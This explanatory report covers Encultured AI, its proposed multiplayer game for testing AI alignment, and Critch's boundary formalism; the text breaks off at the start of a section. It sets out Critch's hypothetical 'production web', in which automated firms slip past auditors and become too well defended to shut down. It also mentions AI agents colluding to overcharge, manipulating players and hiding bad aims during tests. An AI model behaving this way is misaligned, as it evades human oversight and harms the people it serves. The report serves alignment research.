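# Encultured AI and its plan to test AI alignment in a multiplayer video game

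## The founders, their backers and the risk they had in mind

Andrew Critch and Nick Hay founded Encultured AI, a for-profit company in Oakland, California, in 2021. In August 2022 they announced a plan for a video game in which ordinary players would share a world with experimental AI systems, so that researchers could see whether those systems cooperated with people and respected their values. There is no record of a public release of the game. The company now does business as HealthcareAgents and helps patients with their medical records and health questions.

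The plan is part of research on AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act in accordance with what people want and value. Critch and Hay cared most about existential safety, or x-safety, which is work to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Most people who worry about such a catastrophe have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. AI researchers like to score and compare systems on standard tasks called benchmarks. In a post of 8 August 2022, Encultured AI offered to build a testbed for safety research, an environment with tools for running many experiments and benchmarks. The founders hoped it would cover both popular safety topics and some that they thought everyone had missed.

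They described the company there as "a for-profit start-up with a public benefit mission", which does not specify its legal form. LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* classes it as a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. That is probably right, but users of the LessWrong discussion forum can edit the entry, and the founders did not use the term in the post of 8 August or in the announcement of the game.

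Critch dates his role as chief executive and cofounder to 2021, and Protocol Labs' *Encultured AI*, a company profile on a jobs board, also lists 2021 as the founding year. He began working there full-time in spring 2022. The company introduced itself publicly that August in three posts, on the 8th (gaps in safety research), the 11th (why the company would offer a service to consumers) and the 18th (the game itself).

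### Critch and Hay

Critch is a mathematician who earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013 by applying algebraic geometry to machine learning models. While a doctoral student, he cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches decision-making techniques. He then worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital in New York. From 2015 to 2017 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations to work on the control of advanced AI, and from 2017 he worked full-time at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He kept a part-time post there after starting the company, but according to SCAI's *Andrew CRITCH* (2023), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, he was spending most of his time on Encultured AI.

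One of his research subjects is directly relevant to what followed: open-source game theory, the study of games between programs that can read one another's code. People who bargain have to guess each other's intentions, but programs might be able to check them, so cooperation could succeed or fail in ways that ordinary game theory does not cover. The subject matters mainly if there will be many AI systems with different owners, rather than one system that runs everything.

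Hay brought an interest in where values come from. He and Gopal Sarma wrote *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), which builds on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's case that mammals share many emotions because they share the brain structures behind them. Hay and Sarma argued that people trying to align AI with human values should make use of this. By 2022 both founders had come to believe that certain important human values are simple enough for genes to encode and for several species to share. They meant emotional rules of thumb for dealing with other individuals, such as nurturance, playfulness, fear and separation anxiety. This largely explains why a safety company would care so much about play and caretaking.

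### The multipolar risk

Critch began working on the control of AI in 2012, first by building a community of people who took the problem seriously. Most of them discussed unipolar risks, in which one AI system, or the group that owns it, gains decisive power. Around his time at MIRI, he concluded that multipolar scenarios, in which many powerful AI systems and their owners interact and none dominates, would get even less attention. His reason, given in Critch (2024), *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, was that multipolar risks are harder to define concretely enough to study. A researcher can picture an experiment on one misbehaving system, but it is much less clear how to design one for problems that arise from how thousands of systems, companies and governments affect each other.

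Critch first wrote at length about existential safety as a research programme before the company existed. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced the property of prepotence. Roughly, a technology is prepotent if its deployment would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it. A whole industry of AI systems could meet this definition, as could a single machine. They examined how each of twenty-nine existing research directions might help or harm humanity's chances of survival, and warned that progress in any of them could do damage if people deployed it without forethought and oversight. In November 2020 Critch published a post urging more work on settings with many AI systems and many stakeholders, but he did not describe concretely how such a setting could lead to extinction.

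He illustrated the risk in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021. Its main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software firms use it to build a management assistant, which analyses a company's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the assistant can also direct their staff for them. Companies that automate their decisions start to outperform those that don't, so nearly every industry automates.

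The most automated companies also make deals fastest, which gives them a reason to deal with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. In time these firms can meet all of each other's needs. Critch calls the result the production web. One of its members develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant, and within a few years software and robots have replaced almost all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

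At first people benefit, because goods are cheap and plentiful. This abundance also makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, since antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the facilities for their basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to close. Production continues to use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

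Critch then varies the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are spending and why. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that reaches the same result no matter who carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can take the lead along the way. Someone who wants to keep one friend out of the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to separate that friend from the group.

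In the production web, competition keeps the group together. It rewards faster production and weeds out slower production, which works against humans because they are slow. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI changes little, because a competitor takes over its part. Critch sees two complementary remedies. One is to make sure that all the agents involved strongly prefer not to push humanity aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce ways of interacting that are demonstrably more cooperative. He concedes that nobody has worked out what level would be tolerable in any given industry, or what evidence would persuade the parties that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

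The systems in this story are obedient in a limited sense, since managers get the profits they asked for and customers get cheap goods. But as Critch describes them, the companies' real objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters tuned for productive business practice when the assistants were new, and keeping people alive was never among those objectives. The story therefore does contain a failure of alignment, spread over many firms, and a sceptic can challenge it on those grounds. A fully automated firm whose AI truly served its shareholders could join the same trades and produce just as efficiently, so why would it use its resources in a way that kills them?

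Part of the answer is that the damage in the scenario falls on everyone, while a firm that pays to protect the water supply bears the whole cost itself and loses ground to a firm that does not, even if the owners of both want drinkable water. Economists call this a collective action problem. Obedient AI does not solve it and might make it worse by speeding everything up. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch added that some owners and developers would accept the replacement of humanity, and that an obedient AI would serve them as well as anyone else. People deal with collective action problems chiefly through laws and treaties, and the scenario depends on these failing for years while the trend is in plain view. The version with the strict and lax countries is meant to show how they might fail. It is plausible but hypothetical, and Critch himself cites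 work by Hunt (2020) on how competition over safety standards has sometimes raised them, with the pattern varying by industry.

The argument does establish a gap in testing. If harm can come from the way many acceptable systems interact, nobody will find it by examining the systems one at a time. In a summary circulated by a discussion group at Oregon State University, Critch names wars and economies as the relatively obvious processes to think about, suspects that there are many less obvious ones, and asks for more research on making them safe. He later said that he had tried to approach the problem through open-source game theory and then through video game environments with caretaking relationships. A populated game world was one possible way to test how many systems behave together.

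The same outlook helps explain why the founders claimed so little for themselves. When Encultured AI announced the game on 18 August 2022, they said it would not save the world. They said that turning humanity from an unsafe path to a safe one would take more control over the world than they were willing to seek, and they called this attitude central to the company's culture. They wanted the company to be one of many using AI to benefit humanity, and they wanted to make its platform available to other institutions.

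### Why a company

A nonprofit or a university group could have built a research platform, and Critch had experience with both. He has written that it took him most of 2012 to 2021 to see that he should be working on "for-profit feedback loops". He means that a business sells something that helps people, uses the revenue to grow, and has to keep helping them to keep them as customers. A grant also brings in money, but the people the work is meant to help have no say in whether the funding continues.

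Critch does not think that profit does this by itself. He contrasts such businesses with illegal arms dealers and social media companies, which he thinks grow by setting people against each other. He also believes that products persuade people when arguments fail. For example, he thinks the release of ChatGPT did far more to make people in AI policy aware of AGI than all the reports written for that purpose, because most people trust what they have used themselves. His convictions also influenced his philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he advises, now makes grants to for-profit companies without taking shares in return.

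Critch gave this explanation in 2024, after turning to healthcare, and hindsight may have made it neater. The 2022 posts broadly agree with it. In them, the founders argued that the most valuable tools and services are trustworthy and respond to their users' preferences, so safety research on the platform would improve the product. They also argued that growing the game in ways players enjoyed would serve their long-term goals.

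Fighting the effects of competition by entering a competitive market is awkward. One reader of the announcement immediately asked the founders how they would compete while aiming at things other than what players want, since a studio with no safety mission could put all its effort into making its game fun. Critch partly answers this in his later writing. He divides the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining and freight, and industries that serve people and not machines, such as entertainment, healthcare, agriculture and education. He wants the second group to be rich enough to defend their customers' interests. On that view, a successful game company would do some good even before anyone ran an experiment in its game. But this does not show that a company that also pursues safety can outcompete one that only tries to make a fun game.

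### The money and Jaan Tallinn

Very little is certain about who funded Encultured AI. VCBacked's *Encultured AI* (2023), a profile by a site that aggregates data on start-ups, puts the total raised at $4.1 million and dates the latest round, a "Series A", to March 2023. A Series A is usually a company's first large sale of shares to venture capital firms. The profile names no investor and does not break the total down, so it is unclear whether the whole sum came from that round or from several. It also does not cite a Form D, the notice that US companies commonly file with the Securities and Exchange Commission after selling shares privately, which would settle the amount and the date. The figure may well be correct, but it remains unconfirmed without a filing or a statement from the company or an investor.

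Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised computing technology, lists Encultured AI among the teams in its network. Encultured's profile there contains its location, founding year and a short self-description. It doesn't mention an investment, so it is unclear from the listing whether Protocol Labs owns shares in the company.

The best-known person connected with the company is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who was a founding engineer of Skype. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*, he helped found that institute and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and he is an active angel investor, someone who puts personal money into young companies. He also has experience in both of the company's fields, games and medicine. According to the Faraday Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*, he cofounded the medical research company MetaMed and Bluemoon,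 which made the computer game *SkyRoads*.

In 2024 Critch named Tallinn and Hay as his cofounders in HealthcareAgents. When a reader congratulated him in 2022 on founding the company alone, he replied that he had founded it with his cofounder, Nick Hay; he did not mention Tallinn. Tallinn may have joined later, perhaps when the business changed, or he may have been involved from the start and Critch saw no need to mention it in a short reply. Tallinn often backs young companies, so he may have invested in this one, but Critch did not mention an investment or a joining date in 2024, and neither is on the record.

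## What the platform was meant to test

In its post of 8 August 2022, Encultured AI sorted safety topics by who was working on them. Four were "trending", meaning that some professional AI researchers studied them with human survival explicitly in mind. Two were "emerging", meaning that both AI researchers and people worried about extinction had taken an interest, but the two groups barely overlapped. Two were "missing", meaning that AI researchers had studied them from various angles but hardly ever as a matter of human survival. The founders wanted one platform on which researchers could study all eight.

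### Trending and emerging topics

The trending topics were truthfulness, preference learning, interpretability and robustness. A truthful system tells people the truth and does what it and its makers say it will do. Preference learning lets a system find out what people want. Interpretability research helps people understand what a system is doing and why. Robustness research aims to keep a system working in unfamiliar situations and to estimate the risk that it won't. In an appendix, Encultured AI gave examples of existing work, including Paul Christiano and colleagues' widely cited 2017 method for training AI systems on human preferences and Cynthia Rudin's attempts to replace opaque models with ones people can understand.

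Researchers could study all of this without a game, but the platform would have given them a supply of participants who all knew that experiments were going on. If an AI helper promised a player that it would guard a bridge, a researcher could compare the promise with the server's record of where the helper went.

Cooperative AI, one of the emerging topics, aims both to make AI systems cooperate better with people and to prevent collusion, meaning cooperation between AI systems that harms or deceives people. These aims are in tension because cooperation and collusion take the same skills. Two AI merchants that can agree on who delivers grain to which village can also agree to overcharge both villages, and they would get a perfect score for doing so on a benchmark that measured only teamwork.

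The appendix also cites a 2022 result relevant to the multipolar risk. Scott Emmons, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, showed that agents with identical goals do not necessarily cooperate stably, and that this instability occurs in at least 36% of simple symmetric games. So even if every developer gave its AI the same good goals, the systems might still coordinate badly.

The other emerging topic was shared control of a single AI system by people with different values, such as rival geopolitical factions. In a game, two hostile clans might share one building robot. The robot would fail if it obeyed whoever spoke last, or if it always sided with the bigger clan. A reasonable standard for success is that both clans would rather keep sharing the robot than fight over it. The appendix cites a real precedent, Ken Goldberg's "telegardening" platform, which lets many people control one gardening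 robot over the web. Encultured AI wrote that research on whether sharing control this way would reduce existential risk "basically doesn't exist".

By that description, shared control could also have been on the missing list. The founders called culture missing, though according to the appendix it already had attention from AI researchers and from people concerned with existential safety. The three groups are best read as two well-informed people's impression of the field in 2022.

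### Helpers for living things

The founders used the term "life-aligned helpers" for most of what they thought everyone else had missed. Theorists often study abstract agents that have goals and choices but no body. Living creatures have soft bodies, health, boundaries and many defects, and Encultured AI proposed experiments in which AI systems would care for entities with some of these properties. It did not publish pass marks for these experiments. The tests sketched below are based on its descriptions, but the company did not design them.

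Soft embodiment means having a soft, vulnerable body, as people do. The founders saw prosthetics, surgery and the remote operation of robots as the closest existing research, though people in those fields rarely consider what their work implies for human survival. In one possible test, an AI would have to carry an injured character out of a collapsed house. It would need to find a grip that supports the body, limit its force and respond to signs of pain. Getting the character out with broken ribs would count as a failure, even though it would pass a test that scored only the character's final position. The simulation has to model flesh well enough to show when rough handling causes injury, which is one reason the company began with a physics engine.

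Health at several scales is harder to test. People have trouble with their cells and organs, but also with their minds, relationships, communities and international politics. The founders believed that "health" means something common to all of these, and they wanted benchmarks for helping at several scales at once. Suppose an AI looks after a village with a contagious disease. It could stop the disease by locking everyone indoors for a year, but friendships and the food supply would collapse. The AI would fail because it improved health at one scale by damaging it at another. To score this, a researcher needs some measure of a healthy community, and people disagree far more about what makes a community healthy than about what makes a kidney healthy. The founders asserted, without arguing for it, that the use of the same word at every scale is no coincidence.

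They also pointed out that living systems are often suboptimal, so no simple optimisation problem describes them well. An AI helper has to allow for this. If a player keeps a crooked vegetable patch and walks the long way to the well, an AI that rebuilds the patch as a high-yield grid has failed to help. An AI that assumes every mistake is intentional and lets the player starve has also failed. The test is whether the AI can distinguish habits the player enjoys from errors the player would be glad to have corrected, and whether it asks when it can't tell.

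The founders wrote most about boundaries. Their examples include cell membranes, skin, homes, private land and states, along with cognitive boundaries such as the line between accepted and taboo topics. Safety researchers had tried to limit the damage an AI does by telling it to minimise side effects or not to over-optimise. The founders thought respect for boundaries was often a more specific description of what those researchers wanted. A penalty on side effects would be much the same for felling a tree in the wild as for felling one in somebody's yard, but a player cares a great deal about the difference. An AI gathering wood for the village would fail the test if it took wood from a yard without the owner's permission, even if it finished the job.

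### Learning a culture

The other missing topic was culturally grounded AI. People use thousands of languages and sets of customs, which they have to learn from others, whereas cats use roughly the same body language everywhere. Encultured AI argued that people come to share values largely by acquiring a culture, especially in childhood. It wanted researchers to test AI systems in simulations of simplified human-like cultures, and suggested that an AI could in principle learn a culture much as a child does.

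To test an AI, a researcher could place it among players who have developed their own greetings, slang and rules about gifts, then move it to a group with different customs. The AI would pass if it picked up the new customs from the people around it, and fail if it insisted on the old ones or copied the new ones without understanding when they apply.

The founders raised the subtler danger that an AI might change the culture it joins, causing values to drift in undesirable ways. For example, an AI that answers only short commands could lead a whole community to speak that way. Cultures change anyway, so to detect the AI's effect, researchers would need to compare the community with similar groups without the AI. They would also need to decide which changes are bad, since players may pick up a useful habit from an AI and be glad of it.

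One reader of the post doubted that any of this would matter for very capable systems, because an AI far above human level would have strong incentives to ignore human culture, as people mostly ignore the interests of weaker animals. The reader has a point, since knowing a custom doesn't give anyone a reason to honour it. But an AI that wanted to treat people well would have to know what they count as an insult or a gift, so cultural learning is necessary for a good helper, though not sufficient. There is also the separate problem that good behaviour in a test may hide bad aims.

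### The biological evidence

The founders believed that the principles of respecting boundaries are simple enough to carry over from one species to another, and from cells to societies. They looked to biology for support.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, studies gap junctions, channels that connect neighbouring cells. According to Encultured AI's account of his work, opening and closing these channels can return genetically cancerous cells to healthy behaviour and make healthy cells form tumours, without changing the cells' genes. The founders concluded that cancer depends closely on how cells manage their boundaries and called cancer "misaligned cellular behavior".

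If their account is right, a cell's connections matter as well as its genes in some cancers. Applying this to AI relies on an analogy. Cells in one body share nearly all their genes, and evolution has selected them for working together over hundreds of millions of years, while a person and an AI system have no such history. The biology also doesn't support keeping boundaries shut, because health depends on channels opening at the right times.

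Critch (2022) extended the analogy in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, comparing how beliefs and preferences spread between people to how signals pass between the cells of an embryo. He hoped that whatever enables those cells to build a body might help explain when people should let others change their preferences, but he did not propose a principle for deciding this.

The founders' other main source was Panksepp's work on shared mammalian emotions, the basis of Hay's earlier paper with Sarma. That work is evidence about animal brains and emotions. The founders themselves inferred that some human values are simple enough for genes to encode.

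That may well be true and still help AI designers very little. Genes build nurturance in a brain and body that already have hormones, hunger and a long childhood, so they don't have to describe it from scratch. Instructions that are short in genes may have to be very long to work in a machine. Shared emotions also don't determine whom to care for, since a lioness is tender with her cubs but not with a zebra's foal.

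The founders also linked to videos of people who had learned to live around lions and bees. They described these cases as illustrations rather than strong evidence, and said nobody had studied them academically.

### A mathematical definition of a boundary

An AI cannot respect a boundary unless someone can say where the boundary is. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (October 2022) proposed a definition meant to cover cells, people and nations. It belongs to his own series of posts, and he did not present it as a scoring rule for the game, but it is the most exact statement of what he meant by "boundary".

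Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the probabilities for each state depend only on the state before. Every state includes all the details of the world at that moment. He divides the state into four parts, which together include everything and count nothing twice:

- V, the viscera, is the interior of the living system.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the interior mainly controls. It corresponds to the system's actions.
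- P, the passive boundary, is the part of the boundary that the outside world mainly controls. It corresponds to the system's perceptions.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

With a perfect boundary, the environment never acts directly on the interior or on the system's actions. It acts on the passive boundary, and the passive boundary acts on the interior. Light reaches the eye, for example, and the eye sends signals to the brain. In the other direction, the interior affects the environment only through the active boundary. Real boundaries leak, so Critch defines a quantity for the leakage in each direction:

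Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ) )

Here φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and t counts time steps from zero. Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the values for all time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

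Infiltration therefore measures how much observing the environment would help someone who already knows the system's present interior and boundary to predict its next interior and actions. Exfiltration measures how much observing the interior would help to predict what happens outside. The boundary is perfect if both are zero.

In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, so that once the blanket is known, neither set provides further information about the other. Critch calls his boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because he tolerates leaks, and directed because it has separate channels for input and output.

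The full definition also requires the system to make decisions that keep it going. Critch represents these with a decision rule that gives probabilities for the next interior and actions based on the present interior and boundary, without using the environment. He then measures how badly the rule describes what the system does. The rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. A living system survives, in this sense, as long as its rule still describes it fairly well.

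### A walled garden

An example invented for this report shows how the formula works. A player in an online game keeps a walled garden with four flower beds. The interior V is the beds and the player's private plans. The active boundary A is the gate latch, which the player controls, and anything the player says to people outside. The passive boundary P is the doorbell and whatever the player can see or hear beyond the wall. The environment E is the rest of the game, including an AI helper and its plans.

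One afternoon the helper climbs over the wall uninvited and waters one of the four beds. It chose the bed at random before climbing over, with equal chances for each, and gave no sign of its choice. Suppose nothing else about the garden's next state is uncertain. Someone who knows only the garden and its boundary has to guess among four equally likely outcomes, an uncertainty of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone who also knows the helper's plan has no uncertainty, so infiltration at that step is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If there is no infiltration at any other step, the score for the whole period is 2 bits when Agg is the maximum and 0.02 bits when Agg is the average over a hundred steps.

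So far so good: an intrusion has produced a positive score. Small changes to the story produce odd results, however.

| What the helper does | Infiltration at that step | Did the player agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs in and waters a bed it chose secretly | 2 bits | No |
| Climbs in and digs up a bed it chose secretly | 2 bits | No |
| Comes in by invitation and waters a bed it chose secretly | 2 bits | Yes |
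| Shouts its choice over the wall, then climbs in and digs up that bed | 0 bits | No |
| Flattens all four beds at an hour that is the same in every possible history | 0 bits | No |

The invited gardener gets the same score as the intruder because the formula has no term for permission. The vandal who shouts first gets zero because the announcement is now part of P, and the helper's plan adds no further information. The scheduled demolition also gets zero because it was certain to happen, and mutual information measures only things that vary. Critch's causal diagram handles the demolition better, because a researcher who changed the helper's plan and watched the beds would find the forbidden influence.

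If the helper spies over the wall and learns which of eight equally likely hiding places the player has chosen for some treasure, exfiltration is log₂ 8 = 3 bits and infiltration stays at zero.

A helper could also talk the player into tearing up the garden. Its words would arrive through the passive boundary, the expected channel, so infiltration would again be zero. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a simplified account of Critch's definition, made the general point that knowing an attacker can reach you only through the expected channels is little comfort. The post defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, so the helper's persuasion would not count as one. In Part 3b, however, Critch counted it as a violation when an AI interferes with a person's perceptions or thoughts in a way that reduces their ability to decide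 for themselves.

Critch also addressed consent in Part 3a, where he described two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. He argued that neither violates the other's boundary as long as each opens according to its own decision rule. Applied to the garden, this standard correctly implies that the climber violates the player's boundary, because the player's rule might be to open the gate when a friend rings, and the climber bypasses that rule.

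But someone has to identify the player's rule, and the rule that best predicts the garden may not express what the player wants. If the helper climbs in every afternoon, the best prediction is a freshly watered bed every afternoon. Critch suggests, among other error measures, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with the wrong probabilities. With that measure, the smallest average error that any rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration at that step. The best-fitting rule therefore again gives 2 bits for both guest and intruder, so consent has to be established some other way.

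Critch gives the example of an electrician you let into your home to do repairs. The repairs are supposed to be the only way the electrician affects the rest of your life. An electrician who rigs your thermostat to send emails from your account has overstepped, even if they touched only electrical equipment. Permission therefore has a purpose and limits. A game could record who opened the gate, for what job, and whether the helper's later actions served that job. This would probably be a better test than either formula.

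### Attempts to improve the definition

David Dalrymple (davidad), who had a UK government budget of roughly £50 million for his own plan for safe AI, adopted Critch's mathematics and ran into the same difficulty. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he gave the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. Anything that protected boundaries too strictly would prevent the operation. Dalrymple thought that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", rules for opening a boundary properly, would solve this if it worked, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematical details. A reader added that property lines and municipal borders depend on law and custom. The same is true of the garden wall, since the bits may show that it blocks movement, but only the rules of the game establish whose garden it is.

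Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, presented Sam Eisenstat's argument that a Markov blanket can't mark the boundary of an agent that moves. If a model of the world lists what is at each place and time, and a grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees, then no fixed set of places contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else. John Wentworth replied that the model could use variables that travel with the animal, such as its skin temperature. Demski amended his title to allow for this, but worried that such variables might lose the clear causal roles of input and output that Critch needs. A commenter noted that Critch's boundary can already depend on the state of the world, which would let it move.

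The problem is milder in a game, since the server already has labels for each player, helper and wall. But it has no access to the player's thoughts, which belong to the interior, and researchers can't make people live through the same afternoon a thousand times to estimate the probabilities. Using labels also means deciding in advance what counts as one agent. This is harmless for a gardener and a helper, but less so for something like Critch's production web, where the dangerous system is spread over many companies and nobody has labelled it.

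Zarncke's (2025) program in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* looks for agents in unlabelled data from a simulation. It groups variables that carry information about one another and tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing some leakage. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. On simple simulated agents, the program quickly merged any that interacted or shared resources into a single agent. It also treated separate solar panels as one agent when they all responded to sunlight in the same way. This is a serious defect for a multiplayer game, because a player and a helper who worked closely together could be identified as one agent, leaving no boundary between them to respect.

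DeepMind (2022) instead identified agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. Testing for this requires experiments, which developers can run more easily in a game than in the real world. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, dropped the assumption that a blanket is either present or absent and assigned each point in space a degree of separation between 0 and 1. This suits leaky boundaries better, but neither a degree of separation nor a number of bits indicates consent.

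Alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant called Part 3a his favourite thing on LessWrong in the past year, but he had doubts about splitting a boundary into active and passive parts. Some features seem to belong to both parts or to neither, like a gate that the player unlatches and a visitor pushes. Critch proposed settling such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant found the idea interesting but too approximate for his taste.

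Another commenter there objected to treating open boundaries as a special case. A baby begins inside its mother and acquires boundaries over years, a dying person gradually loses them, and people who guard theirs too well end up lonely. These people most need care, and anyone who cares for them has to cross their boundaries constantly. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* discusses whether a few such prohibitions could keep humanity safe. It quotes Dalrymple as saying that an AI that only preserved people's boundaries could protect them from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the Markov blanket. Encultured AI wanted helpers that look after people's cells as well as their communities, so it would have needed tests for neglect as well as intrusion.

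## Why the founders chose a video game and how it was to work

In its post of 11 August 2022, Encultured AI said it wanted a lot of people on its platform because testing whether an AI learns to share another party's values gives a much more interesting result when that party is a person rather than a program. At first the founders expected to pay these people. They wanted the sessions to be fairly painless, partly to avoid making anyone's life worse and partly because people charge more for annoying work. Then the founders decided to go further and offer something people would value for its own sake, which meant running a service.

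Offering the game as a service to customers changes the experiment as well as the budget. Researchers would get more people, for longer and behaving more naturally, than they would with paid participants. But customers can leave an irritating session that paid participants would usually sit through, so the people an AI annoyed most would be the first to disappear from the data.

### Six possible services

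The founders looked for a service whose users might not mind frequent experiments. They compared six candidates on four criteria:

| Service | Can the company grow safely? | Does it yield training data? | Is progress stabilising between states? | Can researchers test physical help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Yes | Yes | Potentially | Yes, in simulation |
| Healthcare | Yes | Hard to obtain, because of privacy rules | Yes | Yes |
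| Agriculture | Perhaps | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy | Perhaps | Hard to obtain, because of privacy rules | Unclear | No |
| Social media | Perhaps | Yes | Not particularly | No |
| Education | With more difficulty | Yes | Not particularly | No |

Safe growth here means that a company can follow market incentives and still end up in line with its founders' goals. An area is stabilising if progress in one powerful country doesn't alarm another. Agriculture does well by that measure because governments worry much less about a rival's farms than about its aerospace and defence industries. But the founders saw no good way to get many people to use a farming tool, so they would have learned little from it about human values.

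Social media had plenty of users, and language models were becoming very popular, but a feed of posts has no bodies in it, so it can't show whether an AI handles a vulnerable person with care. The founders thought that the "metaverse", meaning shared virtual worlds, would eventually make this easier, but they did not want to wait. Therapy and coaching software also lacks bodies, and it involves very sensitive data. In education, parents and governments pay, while people aged 5 to 25 do most of the learning, so a company can grow by pleasing the payers without serving the pupils. The founders also worried that one state might see another's progress in AI tutoring as a means of centralised propaganda.

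Healthcare came close to being chosen. The founders cared deeply about it, and a company that made prosthetics or other wearable devices would help real human bodies. Healthcare got a plain yes on three of the four criteria, while video games got only two. It fell short on access to data, because of the bureaucracy around privacy laws. The founders did not publish weights for the criteria, but this one could reasonably override the others, since researchers can't run a testbed without data. The founders added that groups such as OpenMined, which develops ways to analyse private data without exposing it, were working to improve access.

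Games offered the data and let players and AI systems simulate physical help. The founders also found "fun theory" a compelling way to explore human values. The term comes from essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about what would make life worth living in a future without today's hardships.

The founders asked about training data, although their two planning posts are mostly about testing. If developers trained an AI on records of the game's players and then tested it on the same players, a good score might only reflect familiarity with one community. The founders did not explain how they would keep training and testing separate.

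One reader asked why the company didn't build an in-person community and run its experiments there. Such a community would have real bodies and a real culture, which the game could only imitate. But it would be small, no server would record everything that happened in it, and nobody could restore it from a backup after a failed experiment. Nobody answered the question under the post, but the founders' later argument for "low-stakes" settings is a fair reply.

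### The intended test

Encultured AI started with a physics engine, software that calculates how things in a virtual world move, collide and bend. It wanted "high-bandwidth interactions" between people and AI agents, presumably meaning that they would exchange a lot of information at every moment, through posture, touch and movement as well as words. In many games, by contrast, a player has one character heal another by pressing a key.

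Readers suggested easier ways to begin. When Encultured AI posted its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked why it was building a whole new game, which could fail for mundane reasons even if the AI worked well. The reader suggested putting an AI into *Minecraft* or *Terraria* instead, two popular building games that are easy to modify. On LessWrong, another reader proposed a text-based multiplayer game, because open-source code for such games already existed, language models would fit into them naturally, and image generators could illustrate the scenes for players used to graphics.

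The physics engine is the best answer to both suggestions, because neither blocks nor text can simulate how a body bruises. But this answer covers only the tests of physical care. While the engine was still in development, researchers could have studied promises, property and local customs in an existing game, and they would have learned early whether players would tolerate experimental AI. The founders did not respond to either suggestion in those discussions.

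The announcement by Encultured AI outlines a test that can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. The company builds a game world in which many people have fun in different ways.
2. An experimental AI enters the world and plays alongside them.
3. The AI either leaves the fun intact or spoils it. It might wreck things in the game, or it might subtly change the players' culture in ways they dislike.
4. If the AI ruins the fun for everyone, the company concludes that it probably shouldn't operate autonomously in the real world either.
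5. In the long run, if the game succeeds, the company challenges leading AI laboratories to have their systems "play this game in a way that humans end up endorsing".

In the fourth step, the founders did not claim that an AI that spoils nothing is safe to release, and an AI that fails the test might still be useful under supervision.

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland described the test slightly differently in their survey of alignment research, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). They said an aligned AI should be able to play without ruining the fun or taking over the game world, even if it is capable of doing so. The announcement doesn't include that last condition, but the test needs it, because an AI that leaves a village alone only because it is unable to take it over has not shown good values.

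Larsen and Lifland also explained why the laboratories mattered. Critch was worried about a race in which several developers have comparably powerful AI that is close to improving itself. Each would like more time for safety checks but expects a rival to deploy first, so they all take shortcuts. A standard environment in which failures are visible might help, because developers could point to the same evidence when asking one another to wait. Building more powerful AI might have sped up the race, but Critch could work on the environment without doing so. The plan's weak point was that developers could decline the challenge, and those in a hurry had the most reason to. Encultured AI would have needed a very successful game before refusing would hurt a developer's reputation.

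### What the founders left open

The founders never specified how to measure endorsement, who would judge it, or over what period. They also set no limit on acceptable damage. These choices can reverse a test's result, as a hypothetical example shows.

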